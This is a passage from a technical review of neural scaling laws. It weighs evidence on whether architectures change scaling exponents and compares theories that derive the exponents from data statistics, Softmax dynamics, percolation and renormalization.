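Because the coefficients have dropped out, two architectures with the same p and q should follow the same curve, even if one needs far more compute than the other. Plotting different architectures together would test whether they share exponents.

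### What a better exponent is worth

The earlier example of a better exponent for data carries over to compute. Suppose two methods start with the same loss and have compute exponents of 0.050 and 0.055, with no floor. When the first method's budget has grown by a factor k, the second saves

k^(1 − 0.050/0.055) ≈ k^0.091

The gain from the better exponent is about 1.9 times after a thousandfold increase in compute and 3.5 times after a millionfold increase. If Muon's advantage is a constant factor of 1.4, the gain from the better exponent exceeds it after compute grows about 40-fold.

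Small experiments can miss a change of exponent. By the same arithmetic, the saving after a tenfold increase in compute is only a factor of 1.2, which imperfect tuning could easily hide or imitate.

### Architectures that seem to change the exponent

Some of the clearest evidence that architecture can change the exponent comes from networks that predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Equivariant networks have this symmetry built in, while ordinary networks must learn it from examples. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) compared several widely used architectures that build in symmetry to different degrees. The exponents for model size, data and compute all depended on the architecture, and the equivariant networks scaled better.

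The irreducible loss is probably less of a problem here than in language. The training forces usually come from quantum-mechanical calculations, so the positions of the atoms determine them and the irreducible loss should be close to zero. Tuning could still matter. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also cite work by Brehmer and colleagues, in which ordinary networks trained on rotated copies of the data matched equivariant ones when given enough compute. If that held at every larger scale, equivariance could not give a lasting advantage in the exponent.

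Wang cites a related result by Cagnetta and colleagues. On artificial languages with a hierarchical grammar, convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring symbols step by step, improved faster with scale than Transformers did. In both examples, the better architecture had some of the task's structure built in. Wang suggests comparing two systems on two tasks to see whether the system with the better exponent on one task has the worse exponent on the other. That result would mean that the exponent depends on both the data and the architecture.

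For ordinary text, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found different compute exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, but little difference in scaling for many other innovations they tested. Chen and colleagues credit Kaplan and colleagues (2020) with finding a better exponent for Transformers, but the 2020 paper gave no exponent for LSTMs. An LSTM that makes poor use of distant text may also have a higher loss floor than a Transformer. If a fit gives both the same floor, part of that difference will appear as a smaller exponent for the LSTM.

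### Growing a network during training

Chen and colleagues present the most detailed challenge to invariance in language models. They trained eight families of Transformers on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using about 10^18 to 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOPs). The standard family ranged from 120 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

They tested two main changes. The first, a "boundary operator", rescales the values passing between groups of layers and adds back the output of an early group. The second was growth, in which they copied the middle layers partway through training and then continued training the deeper network. The table shows how many times as much compute a standard Transformer needed to reach the same loss.

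| Variant | At 10^18 FLOPs | At 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, no other change | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary operator, more layers and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra layers alone saved a constant factor, consistent with a change in the coefficient rather than the exponent. The savings from the other changes increased with scale. On FineWeb, the fitted compute exponent was 0.1168 for the variant with growth and 0.1113 for the standard Transformer. On FineWeb-Edu, a second dataset, the values were 0.1146 and 0.1095. The standard error of each FineWeb exponent was below 0.001, so scatter around the fitted lines is unlikely to explain the difference. But this error doesn't include uncertainty about the loss floor, which the researchers fitted on the standard Transformer and used for every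 variant.

The savings in the table compare compute at equal loss, so they don't depend on that floor. If the architectures had the same true floor and differed only in their coefficients, each saving would stay constant. The rising savings therefore rule out a change in the coefficients alone, if tuning was equally good at every size, but they don't rule out a change in the floor.

If growth lowered the floor by 3% of the standard network's reducible loss at 10^18 FLOPs, without changing the exponent or coefficient, an exponent of 0.1113 would give savings of 1.30 times at 10^18 FLOPs and 1.55 times at 10^20, exactly as in the table. The fit is worse for the boundary operator alone, where a lower floor that gave 1.12 at the start would give about 1.21 at the end instead of 1.25. A better exponent seems the more natural explanation, because it is hard to see why growth would lower the floor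 if the floor is the entropy of the text. Still, a hundredfold range of compute is too narrow to distinguish the two explanations. Their predictions differ more at 10^25 FLOPs, where the researchers' exponents imply a saving of 2.7 times and the lower floor would imply about 4.4.

Tuning is the other concern. When the researchers trained the boundary-operator networks with settings tuned for the standard Transformer, the gain in the exponent disappeared and only a constant gain remained, so they tuned each architecture separately. But they used three small sizes (210 to 330 million parameters for the standard Transformer) to derive the rule for lowering the learning rate as size increases, then applied it to much larger networks. If the rule suited one architecture better than another, the gap could grow with size and look like a difference in exponents.

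They also trained a 7.4-billion-parameter network with growth, using about eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. This supports the claim that the improvement continues, but the error is not negligible, because the whole gap between the standard Transformer and the variant with the operator and more layers was about 0.04 in the smaller tuning runs. They did not train a standard Transformer at that scale, so the reported 1.8-fold saving depends on extrapolating the standard curve.

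The effect also depended on how the researchers enlarged the networks. When they increased only the width, the boundary operator improved the coefficient but not the exponent. They suggest that the operator makes otherwise idle layers useful, and that deeper networks have a larger share of idle layers. If so, the exponent depends on both the architecture and the way it is scaled up. However, the best number of tokens per parameter did not change significantly with scale in any architecture for which they tested this, so the allocation exponent stayed near 0.5 even where the loss exponent seemed to change.

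### Loss records from 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss is the loss before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own values, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

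The record covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

If compute grows by the same factor each year, a scaling law with a fixed exponent and coefficient predicts that the loss will fall more slowly over time, because the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage each year and each drop is smaller than the last. So something must have changed, but the dates don't show what. At a loss of 0.8, a fall of 0.156 a year is an annual rate of 19.5%. With no floor, effective compute (actual compute multiplied by any gain in efficiency) must grow about 49-fold a year to produce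 that rate if the exponent is 0.05, or about sevenfold if it is 0.10. A floor would raise both growth factors.

More compute, a better coefficient and a better exponent can therefore all produce the same curve, and so can different training data. A larger share of code in that data, for example, would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's test even if the architecture and size stayed the same. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that needs no new exponent, in which OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used spare compute to scale up quickly.

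The measurements also have weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that the figures may not correct for the change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). This could distort comparisons with the oldest models, but the tokenizer changed well before the bend in early 2026.

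Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded in December with Anthropic's loss curve, which also shows loss falling over time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for a version of OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That version would separate the effect of compute from other factors, but each point would still come from a different training method, so the slope through the points would not be the exponent of any one method.

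To find that exponent, a company would have to train the same method at several scales. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) proposes a similar comparison for measuring algorithmic progress. A company would also train its newest method with the previous year's compute. Equal savings over the old method at both budgets would point to a better coefficient, while a larger saving at the larger budget would point to a better exponent or a lower floor.

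## Where the exponents come from: the data, or mechanisms that ignore the data

Researchers use "universal" for two claims about scaling exponents. One is that different architectures share an exponent when they learn from the same data, although each dataset may have its own. The other is that the exponent stays the same when the data changes. If the data sets the exponent, the statistics of a language limit how fast ordinary networks can improve at modeling it. If the exponent comes from components that nearly all language models share, changing the data changes only the coefficient, and replacing those components might improve the exponent.

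### Exponents from the geometry of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, derive an exponent from d, the number of independent ways in which the data varies. They treat the network as approximating a smooth function on a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold. We can picture the manifold as a cube divided into N smaller cubes, with N proportional to the number of parameters. The network predicts a constant in each small cube, whose sides are proportional to N^(−1/d). The error is proportional to the side length, so the squared error falls as N^(−2/d). If the network instead fits a sloping plane in each cube, the error is proportional to the square of the side length, and the exponent becomes 4/d.

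On this account, all architectures that fit sloping planes share an exponent. The prediction held when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to copy the outputs of random ones, where they could vary the dimension d. It is harder to test on language, because they could establish only a lower bound on d for GPT-type models. An exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, while 0.35, typical of fits that include a floor on the loss, would imply about 11. They also measured d from the activations of trained networks, so it isn't purely a property of the data.

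*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two regimes, only one of which has a universal exponent. If the network's size is fixed and the dataset grows very large, the gap between the loss and its limit for that size shrinks as 1/D, where D is the amount of data. The exponent is 1 for any architecture and any data, provided the limit is smooth. This happens because random variation between datasets shrinks as they grow, which is also why the error of an average shrinks with more samples. But this law describes a network that has little left to gain from more data. When network size isn't the bottleneck, the exponent for data is usually below 1 and depends on the dataset. In image experiments, changing the pictures or adding noise strongly affected this exponent, while merging the labels into broader categories did not.

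### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues replace the dimension of a manifold with two statistics of text. Suppose a network has D tokens to learn from. To use the token n places back, it has to detect a correlation between that token and the next one. The strongest such correlation falls with distance as n^(−c), while the random error in estimating it from D tokens is proportional to D^(−1/2). The correlation stands out from the noise only up to a distance

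n* ∝ D^(1/(2c))

A longer context makes the next token more predictable. The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its limit as n^(−h). If the network makes nearly full use of the tokens within n*, its reducible loss is the entropy that more distant tokens could still remove:

L − L∞ ∝ (n*)^(−h) ∝ D^(−h/(2c))

The scaling exponent is therefore h/(2c), with no parameters fitted to the learning curve. The team measured both statistics on TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles).

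| Dataset | Correlation decay, c | Entropy decay, h | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the usable context 3.7-fold and remove about 35% of the reducible loss. The measured learning curves agreed with the predictions on both datasets over most of the range. But the predictions for the two datasets differ by only about 1.6 times their combined error, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the formula accounts for differences between datasets. Texts with very different values of h or c would test the formula better.

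Counting pairs of tokens gives c directly, but it can't give h because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The researchers therefore estimated h from the losses of trained networks, which makes h less independent than the dimension of a lattice. But they used how the loss changes with context length at the largest dataset size, not how it changes with the amount of data. The curves also agreed across GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style Transformers, Mamba (which carries a running memory through the text) and infini-gram (which counts matching passages).

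The theory also predicts a data collapse, in which the curves of loss against D for different context lengths n coincide once the loss is multiplied by n^h and D is divided by n^(2c). Cagnetta and colleagues found that the rescaled curves nearly coincided on both datasets. The collapse generally got worse when they moved c or h outside the measured range. An exception, which they don't explain, was the LLaMA-style network on TinyStories, whose curves collapsed best with c between 0.6 and 0.7. Like the earlier collapses, each of these compares curves from a single architecture.

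The team's proposed "universality class" consists of networks that learn to use the context within n* faster than n* grows. On each dataset, all members would have the same exponent but could have very different coefficients. The definition is useful because it excludes some learners in advance, since shallow networks and kernel methods, which work with fixed features, should fail the condition. A GPT-2-style Transformer met it on TinyStories for the context lengths tested, up to 12 tokens. The researchers suggest that Mamba-like and convolutional networks may also belong, but they compared predicted and measured scaling exponents only for Transformers.

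In these experiments, n* reached only a few tens of tokens. Current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. The correlations in WikiText change slope at about 32 tokens, so the formula implies a different exponent once n* passes that point.

### Three mechanisms that ignore the data

Liu and Gore make the stronger claim, that current language models share exponents even across datasets. They write the loss as

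L = L∞ + A/t^(1/3) + B/w + C/l

where t is training time (the learning rate summed over all steps), w is the width and l is the number of layers. The data and the details of the architecture affect only A, B, C and the floor.

The time term comes from Softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. To give one token a probability near 1, training has to push its score far above the others, and the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. According to earlier work by the same group, the reducible loss falls as t^(−1/3) for a wide range of data, as long as the right probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. In plain gradient descent the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient, so an exponent of 1/3 means the gradient shrinks as the square of the reducible loss.

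The width term comes from superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. The average squared overlap between random directions in w dimensions is 1/w, and the interference adds a loss of the same order. The depth term comes from averaging. If l layers make similar corrections with independent errors, the squared error falls as 1/l. If the layers instead acted as small steps along a smooth path, the exponent would be 3, but Liu and Gore argue that measurements on language models fit averaging better.

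The exponent for model size follows from the parameter count, which is about 12w²l for a large Transformer of width w and depth l. At a fixed aspect ratio, w and l both grow as the cube root of the parameter count, so B/w and C/l both fall with an exponent of 1/3. In a single pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the data term also has an exponent of 1/3. As shown earlier, two terms with exponents of 1/3 give a compute exponent of 1/6.

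For a given number of parameters, the loss is lowest when w/l = B/(2C), or about 64 with the coefficients fitted to Chinchilla. Near this ratio, changing the shape lowers one term almost as much as it raises the other. Doubling or halving the ratio raises their sum by only 5 or 6%, which is why the shape seems to matter little.

Far from the optimum, the formula predicts a larger effect than Kaplan and colleagues saw. With the Chinchilla coefficients, it predicts that their 6-layer network of width 4,288 has a loss about 0.29 higher than their 48-layer network of width 1,600. That is more than a tenth of the total loss, but the gap they measured was under 3%. The coefficients come from different data, and six layers may be too few for the formula to hold, but the discrepancy is a reason to test the depth term separately.

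### How well the three exponents fit

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer families of Transformers. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor. A good fit of this kind shows that the data are compatible with the theory, but other exponents might fit equally well. Their supplementary fits are more informative because they leave the exponents free.

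| Models | Variable | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (four of eight) | Training time | 1/3 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Layers | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | Tokens | 1/3 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Tokens | 1/3 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The exponents are close to the predictions, but the Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors too low and the Farseer parameter exponent about three. For Pythia, the researchers fixed the width and depth exponents and used six models to fit the two coefficients and the floor. They excluded 10 of the 245 Chinchilla points and 80 of the 404 Farseer points as undertrained. They chose how many points to exclude by minimizing the uncertainty of the fixed-exponent fits, which could favour the predicted values.

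All three families were trained on text, so they hardly test the claim that the data doesn't matter. Henighan and colleagues' parameter exponents for images, 0.13 to 0.24, also came from Transformers and fits with a floor, and they are well below 1/3. The theory might not apply to images if next-pixel probabilities are too spread out, but that would need a separate measurement.

### Power laws from data that has none

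Many theories trace power laws in the loss to power laws in the data, such as the one in word frequencies. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer Transformers on data without such power laws. They linked about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 connections, generated random walks along the connections, and trained the models to predict the next step. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the steps follow a power law, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially. The loss still fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The mean squared error of the power-law fit was about 7 times smaller than that of an exponential fit for model size, and 24 times smaller for data.

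A table counting the steps in the training walks would give a data exponent of 1, which is better than the Transformers achieved. The experiment supports one of Liu and Gore's claims, that a power law in the loss doesn't require a power law in the data.

The same paper gives evidence against a single exponent for all data. The researchers trained two-layer Transformers on four kinds of text, from bigram sequences, in which each token depends only on the one before, to real web pages. They used entropy as a rough measure of complexity, since text with more structure has lower entropy.

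| Training text | Estimated entropy | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model of web text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer Transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer Transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text (FineWeb-Edu) | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The model-size exponent falls by nearly half, mostly in the first step, while the data exponent changes much less. These values aren't comparable with 1/3, because only the width grew and the parameter counts include embeddings. But the vocabulary was the same in every row, so a fixed width exponent of 1 should have given roughly the same model-size exponent throughout.

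The networks may have been too small for Liu and Gore's formula, which describes large, well-trained models. Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that the exponents depend on the range of sizes fitted. When they refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, a much wider spread than the error of 0.01 on the single fitted value of 0.34.

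### Early and late training

The text statistics give data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, and Softmax gives an exponent of 1/3. Liu and Gore propose that each holds at a different stage of training. Early on, a network spreads its probabilities over many tokens, Softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the 1/3 law applies. They call these the high-temperature and low-temperature regimes, by analogy with physical systems that settle into fewer states as they cool. But the 1/3 law would hold throughout the low-temperature regime rather than at a critical temperature.

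Researchers could test this by training the same architecture on several datasets for long enough to cover both stages. The exponents should start at different values of h/(2c) and move towards 1/3 as the predictions sharpen. If they still differed once the predictions were equally sharp, the proposal would be wrong.

The loss floor is another possible explanation. Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the whole loss without subtracting a floor. If the true exponent were 1/3 and 55% of the loss were reducible, the total loss would have a slope of about 0.185, which matches the TinyStories prediction. Subtracting a floor would also raise h, and if h rose to 0.59 on TinyStories, the predicted exponent would be 1/3. The two theories could then give the same exponent but attribute it to different causes. Testing on artificial text with a known entropy would remove this uncertainty.

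The theories also differ on what limits learning. For Cagnetta and colleagues, it is the number of tokens in the dataset, not counting repeated passes, which determines how far back a network can detect correlations. For Liu and Gore, it is mainly the number of training steps, and data appears to matter because each step usually uses new text. Training for several passes over datasets of different sizes would test which explanation is right. If steps are the limit, the loss should keep falling as t^(−1/3) even when text is repeated, whereas if dataset size is the limit, the loss should level off at a value that falls with dataset size as D^(−h/(2c)).

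### Percolation as a model of data

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives scaling exponents from actual critical exponents. It starts from percolation, in which each site of a lattice is occupied at random with the same probability, and neighbouring occupied sites form clusters. At a critical probability, a cluster that spans the whole lattice first appears, and the number of clusters of size s falls as a power of s. In six or more dimensions, the exponent is −5/2 for every lattice.

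In Brill's model, the sites are possible inputs, and a cluster is a set of inputs that one function can handle, so each cluster is a separate subtask. The k-th largest cluster has size proportional to k^(−2). If a network learns the k largest clusters, the clusters it misses add a loss proportional to 1/k. A network with room for N subtasks therefore has a model-size exponent of 1. A dataset of D examples probably includes the clusters down to rank √D, so the data exponent is 1/2. These values assume that the subtasks are easy once the network has found them. Above the critical probability, one cluster dominates, and the theory becomes Sharma and Kaplan's.

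This would explain why quite different datasets share exponents, because percolation exponents don't depend on the details of the lattice. But the dataset has to be near the critical point, and nothing in the model puts it there. Brill suggests that people select such data, because far below the critical point there is almost nothing general to learn, and far above it the task has too many dimensions to learn efficiently.

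The predicted exponents agree modestly with those measured in language models. A reanalysis of the Chinchilla data gives exponents of 0.37 for data and 0.35 for model size, where the theory predicts 0.5 and 1. If the number of subtasks a network can learn grows with its width instead of its parameter count, the prediction for model size drops to 0.387. Brill leaves this choice open and treats the predictions as the best that any learner could achieve, so lower measured values don't refute them. The simulations matched the theory, but they used nearest-neighbour regression on artificial clusters, not neural networks. Looking for such clusters in natural data would test the theory more directly.

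### Renormalizing a network

Peraza Coppola and colleagues apply the renormalization group to learning. They rank patterns in the data by how strongly the network responds to them, and use this rank in place of distance. The strength of the k-th pattern falls as k^(−1−a), and its squared contribution to the right answer as k^(−1−b). Each step averages out the weakest patterns and rescales the ranks. The fixed point is an infinitely wide network. Its outputs follow a Gaussian process, in which the patterns don't interact. The main perturbation is a fourth-power term, as in the standard theory of magnets, and it can represent finite width or a change in the loss function.

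The perturbation grows with each step of the procedure, but with more data the network can learn weaker patterns, so fewer remain to average out and the procedure stops earlier. Networks with different fourth-power terms therefore approach the same scaling law as the amount of data increases. The law's exponents are b/(1 + a) for the systematic part of the error and a/(1 + a) for the random part. These exponents still depend on the data and, through the strengths of the patterns, on the architecture, so the universality covers only the nonlinear details.

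The method's prediction held in simulations. The researchers calculated how to change the settings of a system trained on 1,000 examples to suit one trained on 500. With those changes, the smaller system had the same average error, after suitable rescaling, on the patterns that both could represent.

Other parts of the physical theory don't apply to the network. In a magnet, each perturbation has a single growth exponent y, but the network's fourth-power term connects patterns of every rank, and its effects grow at different rates. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore assign it a scaling interval, from 2b − 1 to 2b. The term is strictly relevant if the whole interval is positive and strictly irrelevant if it is all negative. In their simulations, b = 0.3, so the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6, and this rule alone can't determine whether the term is relevant.

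The equations for each step also depend on how many steps came before, so they have no equivalent of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, the interacting fixed point that gives the three-dimensional Ising exponents. The network's universality is closer to that of the long-range Ising model in its mean-field regime.

The calculation assumes squared error, weak nonlinearity, strong regularization (a penalty that keeps the parameters small) and training with added noise until the network reaches equilibrium. Its approximations also predict the same error on training examples as on new ones, whereas scaling laws for language models describe the loss on text the network hasn't seen.
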